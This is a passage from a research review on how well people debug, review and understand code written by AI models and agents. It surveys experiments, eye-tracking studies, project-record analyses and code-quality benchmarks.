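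Copilot made some mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. In the zoo program, it gave lions feathers. In the path program, it copied the answers to the worked examples into the code instead of calculating them. The copied numbers confused four participants, one of whom had assumed that they must have some special meaning. When programmers read a colleague's odd-looking code, it often helps to ask what the colleague was trying to do, but one participant pointed out that there was nobody to ask about Copilot's code.

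Participants mostly debugged in the usual ways, by reading the code, running it and printing intermediate values. They also moved back and forth between the code and the comments that had served as Copilot's prompts, apparently to see where the two didn't match. Some deleted a faulty stretch of code and rewrote it, and one person replaced the calculator's whole layout. Rewriting avoids having to locate the fault and takes little work when the code is a few dozen lines long, but it would be much less practical for a large program.

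Participants also described some advantages of debugging Copilot's code. Eleven of the 28 praised its style and readability. One said that when debugging their own code, they would "fall into the same traps", whereas Copilot approached the problem from a different angle. Experiments with seeded faults hide this drawback of remembering one's own code. But nobody in the study repaired human-written code, so the comparisons rest on what participants said in interviews, and Copilot has changed a lot since the study.

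*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, suggests that a model's own mistakes can be harder to repair than faults added deliberately. It analysed the work of 917 students in an introductory C course in Auckland. Students described a small program in words, and the model GPT-4o-mini wrote it. If the code failed a set of hidden tests, the student received it unchanged. If it passed, the system had the same model add a small fault, such as counting each negative number twice, before the student received it. In both cases, students could edit the code or send a new request.

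The researchers compared what happened the first time a student received faulty code in each task. Students who edited the code got it working, without another request to the model, in 92% of cases with a seeded fault and 63% of cases with the model's own mistake. The median edit changed 4 characters for seeded faults and 24 for the model's own mistakes. The success rates were 90% and 51% when students who sent a new request were also counted.

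Pădurean and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair test of difficulty. A student received a seeded fault only after describing the task well enough to get a correct program, while many of the other failures came from a poor description. The model's own mistakes were also more common on harder tasks, making up 93% of first responses for adding binary numbers and 33% for counting negative numbers. Even so, the edit sizes show a real difference between the two kinds of fault, and Oertel and colleagues used only seeded faults, the smaller kind.

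### Telling people that a model wrote the code

Half of the participants in the 2024 experiment were told that the code came from Copilot. The other half were not, and 11 of those 14 didn't realise it. The informed group fixed 58% of the bugs and the uninformed group 45%, a statistically significant difference. The informed group also spent more time with their eyes resting on the screen (254 against 207 seconds per task) and reported more effort.

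This result is weak evidence that a label helps. Tang and colleagues had only 14 people in each group and made more than 20 comparisons between them, several of which were only marginally significant. The informed group also seems to have used Copilot more during the repairs, about 11 times per task compared with 6, so some of its additional fixes may have come from Copilot.

A later experiment isolated the effect of labelling code as AI-written. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, which came from versions of two popular open-source projects from before October 2021, when ChatGPT and Copilot were not yet in general use. In two of the four files, the researchers marked certain passages as the work of CodeForgeAI,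 an AI tool they had invented. The label included a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. They rotated the labels, so some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it.

An eye tracker recorded each *fixation*, when the eye rests on one spot for at least a fifth of a second, and each *saccade*, the quick jump from one fixation to the next. Total fixation time shows how long someone spent taking in a passage. Longer saccades suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading.

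Reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer. The label added about 5 seconds to a typical 15 for a six-line passage with nested conditions, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex passage of 25 lines. It made almost no difference for very short or simple passages. The length of the jumps didn't change, and Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

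Jump length is an indirect measure of thoroughness, however. A reviewer who pauses longer on each line and thinks harder about it is arguably more thorough, even if the jumps stay the same length. The researchers put faults into the files to make the reviews realistic but didn't score whether anyone found them, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time was useful.

The label also came with the prompt, which 14 of the 32 reviewers said they had used, either as a requirement to check the code against or as an explanation of what the code did. Some of the extra time may therefore have been spent comparing the code with the prompt, rather than being due to suspicion of AI. Repeating the experiment with a label but no prompt could separate these explanations.

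Twenty reviewers said they reviewed all code the same way. The other 12 said they looked for different things in labelled code, depending on what they expected from AI. Those with more trust in AI concentrated on style and consistency, while those with less concentrated on the logic. One test manager expected people to make more errors of logic than AI. If reviewers look mainly for the faults they expect, a label could make some faults easier to find and others easier to miss.

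Other labels have similar effects on attention. Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, had 37 students review six bug fixes in a charting program of about 300,000 lines, presenting some as the work of a senior developer and others as that of a junior one. The students looked at the code differently depending on the label, but their performance, including the number of correct answers, did not differ significantly. They said afterwards that the author's experience hadn't influenced them. The study didn't compare people with AI, but its result is a good reason not to take a change in gaze as evidence of a change in how many faults people find.

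Tang and colleagues may have found a benefit because their label was true. Copilot's mistakes were often odd, and people who knew where the code came from could look for that kind of mistake and compare the code with the prompt. The CodeForgeAI label could not help in this way because it was false. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it directly.

### Review and repair in real projects

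Practitioners' own accounts are similar to the eye-tracking results. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less, but reported much the same range of checks for AI and human work. Oertel and colleagues also found no clear rise in checking when people had used a model. At least in these studies, distrust of model-written code doesn't seem to lead people to check it in new ways.

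Many code changes made by AI agents get no human check. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared AI-generated and human pull requests in the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. When people took part, they often gave the agent instructions instead of evaluating the code themselves. Counting review comments can therefore overstate human oversight.

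People may take longer to review AI-generated code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when the code was AI-generated. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful, that the code had more problems, or that agents needed more attempts to respond to a comment.

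Project records also show who repairs agents' code after it has been merged into the main program. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (*Who Finishes the Job?*, 2026) followed merged pull requests from five coding agents in popular open-source projects, nearly all from the first seven months of 2025. They looked for later changes that fixed a problem the original change had introduced, and used human judges and a language model to confirm each match. About 4.5% of the agents' changes had a confirmed fix within 30 days. The same agent opened 70% of those fixes, and people opened 27%. When a person had made the original change, people opened 89% of the fixes.

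The split varied widely between agents. People opened 38% of the fixes to code from OpenAI's Codex but only 5% of the fixes to code from Copilot, which by then could also work as an agent. These figures show who submitted each fix, not necessarily who diagnosed the fault. If a developer spent an hour tracing a failure to one function and then told an agent to change it, the fix would count as the agent's. The study also didn't measure how long any fix took.

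The evidence is mixed on whether agents' changes contain more faults than people's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.6 times as high for agents' changes as for human changes in the same projects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced known bugs to the changes that introduced them and found that agents' pull requests were slightly less often responsible than people's. Neither result shows how hard the faults were to find.

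As of December 2026, no published controlled experiment appears to have had professional developers repair agent-written code in a large repository. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) described human studies of coding with agents as "emerging but sparse", and studies of repair still seem to be sparse. Existing experiments test people on small programs, and studies of large projects count changes without observing the people who do the debugging.

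In the nearest study, *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and Gulwani (2025) watched 19 developers use an AI agent on 33 open issues (reported bugs and requests) in projects they had already contributed to. The developers resolved about half of the issues. They did better when they took an issue step by step than when they asked the agent for a complete solution at once, and better when they worked on its output instead of just accepting it. They had trouble trusting the agent's answers and working with it on debugging and testing. These developers already knew the projects, so their success rate is probably a poor guide to how people would do with a large program that an agent had written and nobody on the team had read.

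## How well developers understand code that a model wrote for them

People who write a program usually come to understand it as they work. Someone who programs a board game has to decide where to store the board, when a turn ends and what counts as a win. When a version doesn't work as expected, they learn that one of their assumptions was wrong. By the end they have a *mental model*, an idea of how the parts fit together that lets them predict what the program will do. Having made some mistakes themselves, they also know which ones are easy to make.

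A person who asks an agent for the same game can leave most of these decisions to the agent. If the first version works, they don't have to find out how it works. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, argues that developers form at least a partial mental model of code they write, even when it is messy, but may accept generated code without forming one.

Developers who accept a model's code can still understand it if they review it carefully and trace how it runs. Storey acknowledges that programmers have always used libraries and copied snippets they didn't fully understand, but thinks the gap between the code and their understanding of it can now grow faster and is harder to notice.

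### Individual and team cognitive debt

One name for this gap is *cognitive debt*, modelled on *technical debt*, the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. The term has at least two senses. Storey uses it to mean a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of a system. In one of Storey's examples, a student team in an entrepreneurship course had reached the point by the eighth week where simple changes broke things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

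*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt more broadly, as the accumulated gap between the understanding available to an individual or team and the understanding they need for current or future work. By this definition, the size of the debt depends on the work, since a developer who only has to change the colour of a button doesn't need to know how the program calculates tax.

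A team can deal with faults in code that most of its members don't understand. Suppose one of five developers understands the payment code. The other four would struggle with a fault there, but the team can rely on that one developer. If that developer leaves, the team's debt jumps, even though the other four know as much as before.

Evidence for the team sense is mostly testimony. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, most of them articles by practitioners. The writers describe debt that builds up unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests, until someone has to change or explain the code. One says that a ten-minute fix can turn into a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. The review doesn't measure how common such experiences are. Many accounts also respond to a single blog post by Storey, although the review left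 out those that only restated it.

Storey suggests warning signs such as changes with surprising effects, reluctance to touch parts of the system, and newcomers who can't get up to speed. All of these can have other causes, including messy code. Experiments have mostly studied the individual sense, which is easier to measure because researchers can question one person about one program.

### Writing the code compared with accepting it

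*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of individual cognitive debt. It reports an experiment in which 54 computer science students at two US colleges had 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a browser game like tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn, and the first to fill a whole row or column wins. The students worked in three files: HTML for the page's structure, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for the game's rules.

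The researchers randomly gave half the students an agent that edited their files and let them accept or reject the edits. The other half got a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The researchers chose a restricted chatbot because a complete ban on AI is hard to enforce online. The experiment compares accepting code with writing it. It can't test for a machine-source effect, because nobody worked with code that another person had written.

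Agent users finished faster and met more of the game's requirements. The researchers then gave students a surprise test of 12 questions about their own code. Students couldn't look at their files, but some questions included a snippet from them.

| What the student had to do | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Select the names of functions and page elements that appear in their code | 70% | 79% |
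| Pick which of two equivalent snippets is theirs | 59% | 96% |
| Say what a displayed snippet is for | 63% | 86% |
| Say what would happen if a displayed snippet were different | 74% | 75% |

Across the four types, agent users averaged about 67% and chatbot users about 84%. Balepur and colleagues report a Cohen's *d* above 0.8 for comprehension as a whole. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within a group. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.8 means that a randomly chosen chatbot user would outscore a randomly chosen agent user about 71% of the time.

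The widest gap was in recognizing snippets. People who typed a snippet should recognize it, whereas agent users did little better than the 50% they would have got by guessing. This gap is the least relevant to debugging, because someone who is debugging has the code on the screen and doesn't need to remember it. The gap on questions about purpose is more worrying, because students could see the snippet and agent users still did much worse. But there was no gap on the questions about changes, which come closest to the reasoning that debugging requires. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code.

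Agent users also had more code to understand, with JavaScript files averaging 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users. The chatbot users' games were less complete, which might have made their questions easier, but the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how many requirements each game met. They don't report adjusting for file length.

The students first took a short quiz on web programming. Chatbot users who did better on the quiz also built better games, while almost all agent users built good games, whatever their skill. Skill still predicted comprehension in both groups, so a teacher or manager who saw only the agent users' finished games couldn't have told which students understood the code.

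### Extending the program without the agent

Next, students had 20 minutes to extend their own game. They had to add a win for occupying all four corners, make one player's symbols red and the other's blue, and add a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot, so the students who had used the agent now had to write code too.

After adjustment for background skill, agent users scored about 4 percentage points higher. The difference is well within chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to separate two influences behind it. The agent users' better starting code went with a gain of about 18 points, and their weaker comprehension went with a loss of about 20. (The model attributes a further 6 or 7 points in their favour to neither, an amount it can't distinguish from zero.)

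The estimate for comprehension is less secure than the quiz results because the researchers could randomly assign tools but not comprehension. Some students may have been better programmers in ways the background quiz missed, and so both understood more and extended their games more successfully.

Students also made only one extension. A better starting program helps a student once, but poor comprehension could slow every later change. If it did, agent users would fall behind over a longer project unless they could keep using the agent, as most developers can.

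### Smaller differences in larger programs

Two experiments with existing web applications found no clear difference in comprehension. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, asked 15 graduate students to add two features to a 3,818-line sports application, the first without GitHub Copilot and the second with it. The students' code passed an average of 4.2 of 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it. Their average score on questions about the application was 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

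Students always used Copilot second, so they already knew the application by then. That should have raised their second score, so a stable score may hide some loss of understanding. However, tiredness late in the session, which lasted nearly two hours, could have lowered the second score.

The other experiment used a larger program, a shopping website with about 250 files. *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 21 students who added user registration to the site. Eleven could use ChatGPT, and ten could use only ordinary web resources. Afterwards they sketched how the parts of the system were connected and judged statements about the code. The ChatGPT group averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other group averaged 0.62.

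This result is weak evidence that ChatGPT made no difference. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads gives a 95% interval for the difference from about 25 points lower with ChatGPT to 20 points higher. The 17-point gap in the zic-zac-zoe experiment falls inside that range, so a study of this size could easily have missed a gap that large.

Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages hide differences in how people used AI. They sorted participants into three groups. Eight "AI-steered" developers let AI plan and carry out the work, or were lost without it, and scored 0.36. Ten "understanding-gated" developers planned the work themselves but often needed help to carry it out, and scored 0.76. Three "self-sufficient" developers needed no help and scored 0.73. But the researchers used the sketches, the answers and the task results to form these groups. People with poor sketches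 were more likely to be placed in the AI-steered group, so the sorting itself partly explains that group's low score.

Sample size is probably not the only reason the three studies differ. Balepur and colleagues asked about programs that half the students had written almost entirely themselves. In the two larger applications, most of the code was new to everybody, with or without AI, so writing one feature by hand could give only a small advantage. The students using AI on these applications also had to do more than those with the zic-zac-zoe agent. ChatGPT users had to work out which files to put its code in, and Copilot users often pasted or edited suggestions themselves. Finally, half of Balepur and colleagues' questions tested recall, and they too found no gap on their questions about the effect of a change.

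### Beginners reading model-written functions

Beginners can struggle to follow even a few lines of model-written code. In Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, 32 students from introductory courses each read five short Python functions from Code Llama, an earlier code-writing model. For each function, they first predicted from a description what it should return for three inputs, then read the code and predicted what it would actually return. They succeeded on only 32.5% of the 160 tasks.

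Zi and colleagues gave students functions written by a model, half of them wrong, to see whether the students would notice. One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and sort the results, so that "cat" and "dog" become "god" and "tac". Instead, it reversed the words again after sorting them, and returned "dog" and "cat". A student who assumed that the code matched its description would predict the wrong output. The researchers list this kind of trust, called *automation bias*, among the students' main difficulties, along with unfamiliar Python syntax and barriers for those whose first language wasn't English.

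The students' low score is a reason to doubt that beginners can check a model's code. The students didn't read any human-written functions for comparison, so we can't tell from the score whether they understand model-written code less well than human-written code.

### Habits that go with better comprehension

Some people understand model-written code much better than others who use the same tool. Researchers have looked for habits that go with better comprehension, but they haven't assigned people to adopt those habits, so they can't tell whether the habits cause it. Skilled programmers, for example, may read code more carefully and also understand it better for other reasons.

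Among the 27 agent users in the zic-zac-zoe experiment, the seven who sometimes accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, which was still below the average for chatbot users. The six who sometimes accepted edits automatically by sending their next request averaged 62%. The first group had also done better on the background quiz (71% against 60%), which could explain part of the gap between the two groups.

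The wording of requests also mattered. The nine students who wrote some requests in code terms, for instance by naming the page element where a message should go, averaged 74%, while the 25 who copied requirements from the task description averaged 65%. The two groups had nearly the same background skill, but they overlap heavily because almost everyone copied at some point. The result fits Oertel and colleagues' finding that people who copied more of the task were slower to find faults.

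The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, among the lowest averages. The most likely reason is that people ask for explanations when they are confused. Such requests made up only about 5% of prompts, so this average is a poor guide to whether explanations help.

Balepur and colleagues also found that agent users whose JavaScript had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments understood it better. The result for comments is more surprising, since programmers write them to make code clearer. Perhaps some students read the comments and skipped the code. One student said that comments made it easy to see where new features belonged, but that the program as a whole was much harder to understand without having fully reviewed the code. To find out whether comments do any harm, researchers would have to give people the same program with and without them.

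In the Copilot study, comprehension was most closely linked to going back to look at the code after writing or inserting some. The eight students with higher scores did this an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the seven with lower scores. The lower-scoring students spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, while the others spent 8%. Qiao and colleagues point out that a student can read a response without checking how its code fits into the program.

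In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use a coding agent to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. The developers then explained what they had done and how their solution worked, and their explanations were scored out of 14. One developer's code passed 112 of 136 tests, but that developer scored 0 and said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Another developer scored 10, though their code passed only 31 tests.

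The four developers who did well on both measures had the source code open for only 1.5% of the session. They spent about a quarter of their time watching the agent work and checked the running application more than the others did. They may have learned from watching the agent what they would otherwise have learned from reading the code. Asking the agent to check its own work was no substitute for checking it personally. Developers with lower understanding scores made such requests more often (22% of prompts against 15%).

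The four who did poorly on both measures wrote the most detailed prompts, with specific data values, rules and pieces of code. The zic-zac-zoe students showed the opposite pattern. In a program of about a hundred lines, someone who can phrase a request in code terms probably knows the code. In a large application, a developer may write a long technical prompt because the agent's last attempt failed. Chance is also a good explanation for the difference, since one study had ten people and the other had nine prompt-writers.

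### Whether comprehension scores predict debugging

Nobody in these comprehension studies had to find a seeded fault, so the link to debugging is indirect. The best evidence for that link comes from Oertel and colleagues, whose participants found faults faster when they had rated their own understanding more highly. The students who understood their zic-zac-zoe code better were also better at extending it, which requires some of the same knowledge as debugging, such as where the program checks whether a game is over.

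Qiao and colleagues included two questions about bugs in their quiz. One asked which function to inspect if a form failed to reset its fields. Students did about equally well on these questions with and without Copilot. But two multiple-choice questions are a very limited test of fault localization, and 15 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Qiao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin on learning a new programming library, in which AI users fell furthest behind the others on debugging questions.

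Developers who understand code can't always repair it. The understanding-gated developers in the shopping-website study scored as well as the self-sufficient ones, and most drew correct diagrams of the system. But only three of the ten finished the registration feature, and none finished a similar login feature without outside help. They got stuck on details such as code that has to wait for a response, or the exact way to call the database. Some who had ChatGPT lost a lot of time in rounds of debugging with it.

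Low comprehension scores are more informative than high ones. Someone who can't say what a function is for will probably have trouble diagnosing a failure in it, but a high score doesn't show whether they could repair the function, particularly if many of the questions only tested whether they remembered its name.

### Tools and team practices

To help developers keep up their understanding of the code, many of the sources that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed recommend a *comprehension gate*, a rule that nobody may merge code they can't explain. In one version, an agent quizzes the developer and blocks the change until the answers are good enough. Other sources recommend limiting each change to what a person can review in one sitting, or scheduling team sessions to go through AI-written code. Storey suggests having developers explain code they didn't write, and warns against relying on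 AI-written documentation, which can make a team seem to understand code when it doesn't.

Neither work tested whether these proposals improve comprehension or debugging. Participants in the seeded-fault experiment described similar habits. Seven said they asked the model for smaller pieces of code, and six said they spent extra time understanding its solutions. Oertel and colleagues didn't compare these participants' results with those of the others.

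There is a little evidence that interfaces affect how people understand such code. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Chou and colleagues in which 16 people used a tool that displays an agent's project as a graph. The tool shifted their understanding towards how the components relate. That could help with faults that span several files, but it doesn't yet show that people find such faults sooner.

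The intervention with the best evidence is the restricted chatbot from the zic-zac-zoe experiment, because the researchers assigned it at random and measured a large benefit. It worked by making people write the code, but few would choose it, because it also made them slower and left their games less complete. Agent users recognized that they understood their code less well, yet students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. Even those who had used only the chatbot rated it 2.7 out of 5 for future tasks, compared with 3.9 for the agent and 4.1 for being able to switch between the two. Balepur and colleagues suggest building tools that decide which parts of a program the user should write and which the agent can handle, but they haven't yet tested one.

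## Whether model-written code is harder to debug than human-written code

To find out whether model-written code is harder to debug than equally unfamiliar human-written code, researchers have to give people code that is new to them and vary only whether a model or a human wrote it.

### A fair comparison

A good experiment would have several programmers and a model each solve the same tasks. Researchers would then time people who had seen none of the solutions as they repaired faults in some of the human versions and some of the model's. The experiment would need several programmers because people's code varies so much that comparing the model with only one might just show that this programmer writes unusually clear code.

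The faults would have to be equivalent in both versions, which is hard to arrange because researchers can't make the same small change to two versions that have no line in common. One might loop through a list of invoices, while the other filters the list in a single expression. Researchers could instead choose faults that cause the same failure, such as leaving out every invoice dated the last day of the month, so that everyone starts from the same failing test.

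An experiment that put equivalent faults in model-written and human-written code would show whether the surrounding code affects how quickly people find them. A second experiment could leave each writer's real mistakes in place, because a model's mistakes may be easier or harder to find than a person's. If people were slower with the model's code only in the second experiment, the cause would be the kind of mistakes the model makes, and tidier code wouldn't help much.

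No published experiment appears to meet all these conditions, so the evidence has to come from studies that meet some of them.

### The unfamiliarity effect in human-written code

Project records from before coding agents show how often and how quickly developers fixed each other's bugs. Zhu and Godfrey (2021), in *Mea culpa*, examined 10,182 fixes of single-statement bugs in 100 popular Java projects. They traced each bug to the *commit* (a saved set of changes) that introduced it and checked whether the same developer had fixed it. A different developer fixed the bug in 44.3% of cases. The median time from the bug's introduction to its fix was less than one day when developers fixed their own bugs and 148 days when someone else did.

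Most of this gap probably has little to do with how hard the bugs were to debug. The 148 days are counted from when the bug entered the project, so they include any time before anyone noticed it. Developers also fix many of their own mistakes while they are still working on a feature, before anyone else has seen the code. The middle half of developers' fixes to their own code changed between 4 and 738 lines, compared with 2 to 15 lines for fixes by others, which suggests that many developers corrected their mistakes during larger work. *The Dangers of Non-Self-Fixed Architecture Technical Debt and Its Impact on Time-to-Fix* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the speed advantage of fixing one's own code depends heavily on context.

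Oertel and colleagues give a better but still rough estimate. Their participants took about 2.7 times as long per fault in code they had not seen before as in their own code. The effect could be larger in a program too big to read in a few minutes.

The effect arises partly because a newcomer has to work out what earlier developers were trying to do. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026) points out that the professionals in the 2017 experiment by Böhme and colleagues found four bugs very difficult to diagnose, and blamed the difficulty on undocumented flags, functions and data structures. Humans wrote all of that code, so poor documentation predates model-written code.

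### New developers working on AI-assisted code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to a fair comparison, with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, about half of them added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, some with AI assistants (mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor) and the others without AI. In the second phase, the other 75 participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it, without AI, to include the cost of a recipe in the search.

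| | Extending AI-assisted code (40 people) | Extending unassisted code (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth, a maintainability score from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines that the tests run | 70% | 70% |
| Average rating of own productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. In a second analysis, which adjusted for the first developer's skill and for interruptions, Borg and colleagues estimated that code from habitual AI users took 13% less time to extend, with an interval from 46% less to 33% more.

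The experiment is therefore good evidence against a very large penalty for AI-assisted code, but it could have missed a moderate one. Borg and colleagues had wanted at least 128 people in the second phase, which would have given them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. With 75, the chance was 57%. The times were also noisy, because nearly half of all participants worked in more than one sitting and many of the times are participants' own estimates.

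Developers who extended AI-assisted solutions were more likely than those who extended unassisted ones to make a method with many branches even more complex (55% against 31%), partly because the AI-assisted solutions tended to start with more such methods. But these developers were also more likely to simplify such a method (20% against 9%), so it's hard to say which code ended up easier to work with.

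Adding a feature also differs from finding a fault, because someone debugging often starts without knowing which part of the program is responsible, whereas these developers knew where to work once they had found the recipe search. And the two groups read mostly the same code. The original application had about 2,500 lines. The median AI-assisted solution added 123 lines and the median unassisted solution added 166, so any difference between AI-assisted and human code had to show up in a small part of the program.

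Borg and colleagues handed on only working solutions, and people had been closely involved in writing them. Of the 39 AI-assisted solutions, 17 came from developers who used the assistant for almost every statement and 12 from developers who used it only sometimes. The experiment ran in late 2024 and early 2025, and nobody gave the whole task to an autonomous agent. Its result may therefore not hold for programs that an agent wrote alone.

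### Bloat and decay in agents' code

Programs can become much longer when a model writes more of the code. One participant in the first phase relied on the AI as much as possible and added 10,788 lines for a single feature, while nobody in the unassisted group needed more than 660 lines for it. About 90% of the added code was comments, tests and a library for styling web pages. The solution still had the second-highest CodeHealth score of that phase, because CodeHealth averages over files and doesn't penalize long programs.

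*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on repeatedly extending their own programs, using 36 problems with 196 steps in total. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for text. It then adds support for two more programming languages, search by code structure, automatic corrections, and finally support for three more languages. At each step, the agent receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the previous conversation or the tests. An early shortcut, such as writing Python-specific rules into the search itself, makes the later steps harder.

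The researchers used two measures of quality. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Structural erosion* shows how far a program's decisions have piled up in a few complex functions. To calculate it, give each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 3 and 49 lines, and one large function with a complexity of 21 and 100 lines. Each small function has a mass of 3 × √49 = 21, for a total of 210. The large function has a mass of 21 × √100 = 210, so erosion is 0.5. Splitting the large function into five functions with a complexity of 5 each would reduce erosion to 0, even though the program would still make the same decisions.

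Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models and compared the models' code with code from 473 open-source Python projects. The table also includes some newer models from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page.

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| 473 open-source projects, average | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 15 models in the original study, average | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
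| GPT-5.5, with instructions to avoid bloat | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The agents' code also got worse as they extended it. Erosion rose in 77% of their runs, compared with 53% of the open-source projects' histories. In a command-line tool that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, in which each of seven options had two almost identical branches.

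Code like this could well be harder to repair. If the agent copied a mistake along with the rest of a branch, a person has to correct every copy, and a test that uses only one option won't reveal the copies in the others. In the 2017 experiment, which used only human-written code, partial fixes made up a fifth of the professionals' incorrect patches.

But Orlanski and colleagues didn't have anyone debug the programs, and Scalabrino and colleagues found that complexity scores predicted comprehension poorly, at least for methods of up to about 70 lines. Even for the agents, erosion barely predicted whether the next step would pass its tests (a correlation of −0.02, compared with −0.21 for program length). Length also correlated more strongly with the cost of the next step (0.50) than erosion did (0.17). If people are similar, the amount of code is a bigger problem than how its decisions are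 arranged.

The comparison with open-source projects probably exaggerates the difference between people and models. The agents weren't doing the same tasks as the people, and they had nobody to review their work or ask them to tidy up. The 137 patterns were meant to catch habits that agents are known for, so they would tend to miss a person's different bad habits. Rates of decay are even harder to compare, because an agent's step adds a whole feature, while a commit may change a single line. But the projects' popularity doesn't explain the gap. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub's version of likes) had an average erosion of 0.33, about the same as the rest.

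Instructions can prevent much of the bloat. When GPT-5.5 was told to avoid it, its verbosity was close to the open-source average and its erosion was lower. However, it then passed all the tests at 9.2% of steps instead of 14.8%, and its code usually still got worse over time.

### What happened when projects adopted Cursor

*SlopCodeBench* leaves people out of the process, but *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examined real projects that had started using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Borg and colleagues describe it as a difference-in-differences study of 806 GitHub projects. This method compares the change in projects that adopted a tool with the change over the same period in projects that didn't, so that trends affecting both groups cancel out. Development sped up considerably for a while after adoption, but the increases in code complexity and in warnings from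 automatic code checkers lasted.

In a sample of warnings, new ones about complexity rose from an average of 7.6 to 22.9 per project per month. Those about naming conventions rose by 21.3, and those about leftovers such as unused variables by 16.2. Part of the increase must come from the extra code, since more code produces more warnings even if each line is as good as before. A developer looking for a fault in such a project still has more code to search and more leftovers to rule out.

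The study can't separate the effect of the model's code from the effect of how people used it. It suggests two possible causes: models may have learned from low-quality code, or developers may have accepted code without reviewing it properly. Only the first is an effect of a model having written the code, since a team that stopped reviewing code written by its own members would probably also see more warnings.

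### Stronger models write more maintainable code

Much of the evidence on code quality comes from models that few people still use. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews this research. Liu and colleagues found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of 4,066 ChatGPT solutions. Paul and colleagues compared Java code from Gemini Pro, ChatGPT, Codex and Falcon with professionals' solutions. Code from all four models had more *code smells* (patterns that often indicate poor design) than the professionals' code, and the gap was larger for more complex tasks.

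Kadam also tested thirteen current models, partly on benchmarks for agents and whole repositories such as SlopCodeBench and FrontierCode. The more capable models wrote more maintainable code. If that trend continues, any difficulty caused by untidy code should shrink. It's still unclear whether debugging gets easier too, because Kadam's tests scored the code and didn't involve people looking for faults.

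Results on the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard are more mixed. The newest models pad their code less than those of early 2026, and GPT-6 Astra at extra-high effort is less verbose than the open-source average. But all the newest models have higher erosion than the open-source average, and GPT-6 Sol, at 0.75 to 0.79, is worse than most older models. Erosion also varies with the effort setting. Opus 5.5 scored 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at extra-high effort, so two teams using the same model could end up with quite different code.

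### Whether models make different mistakes

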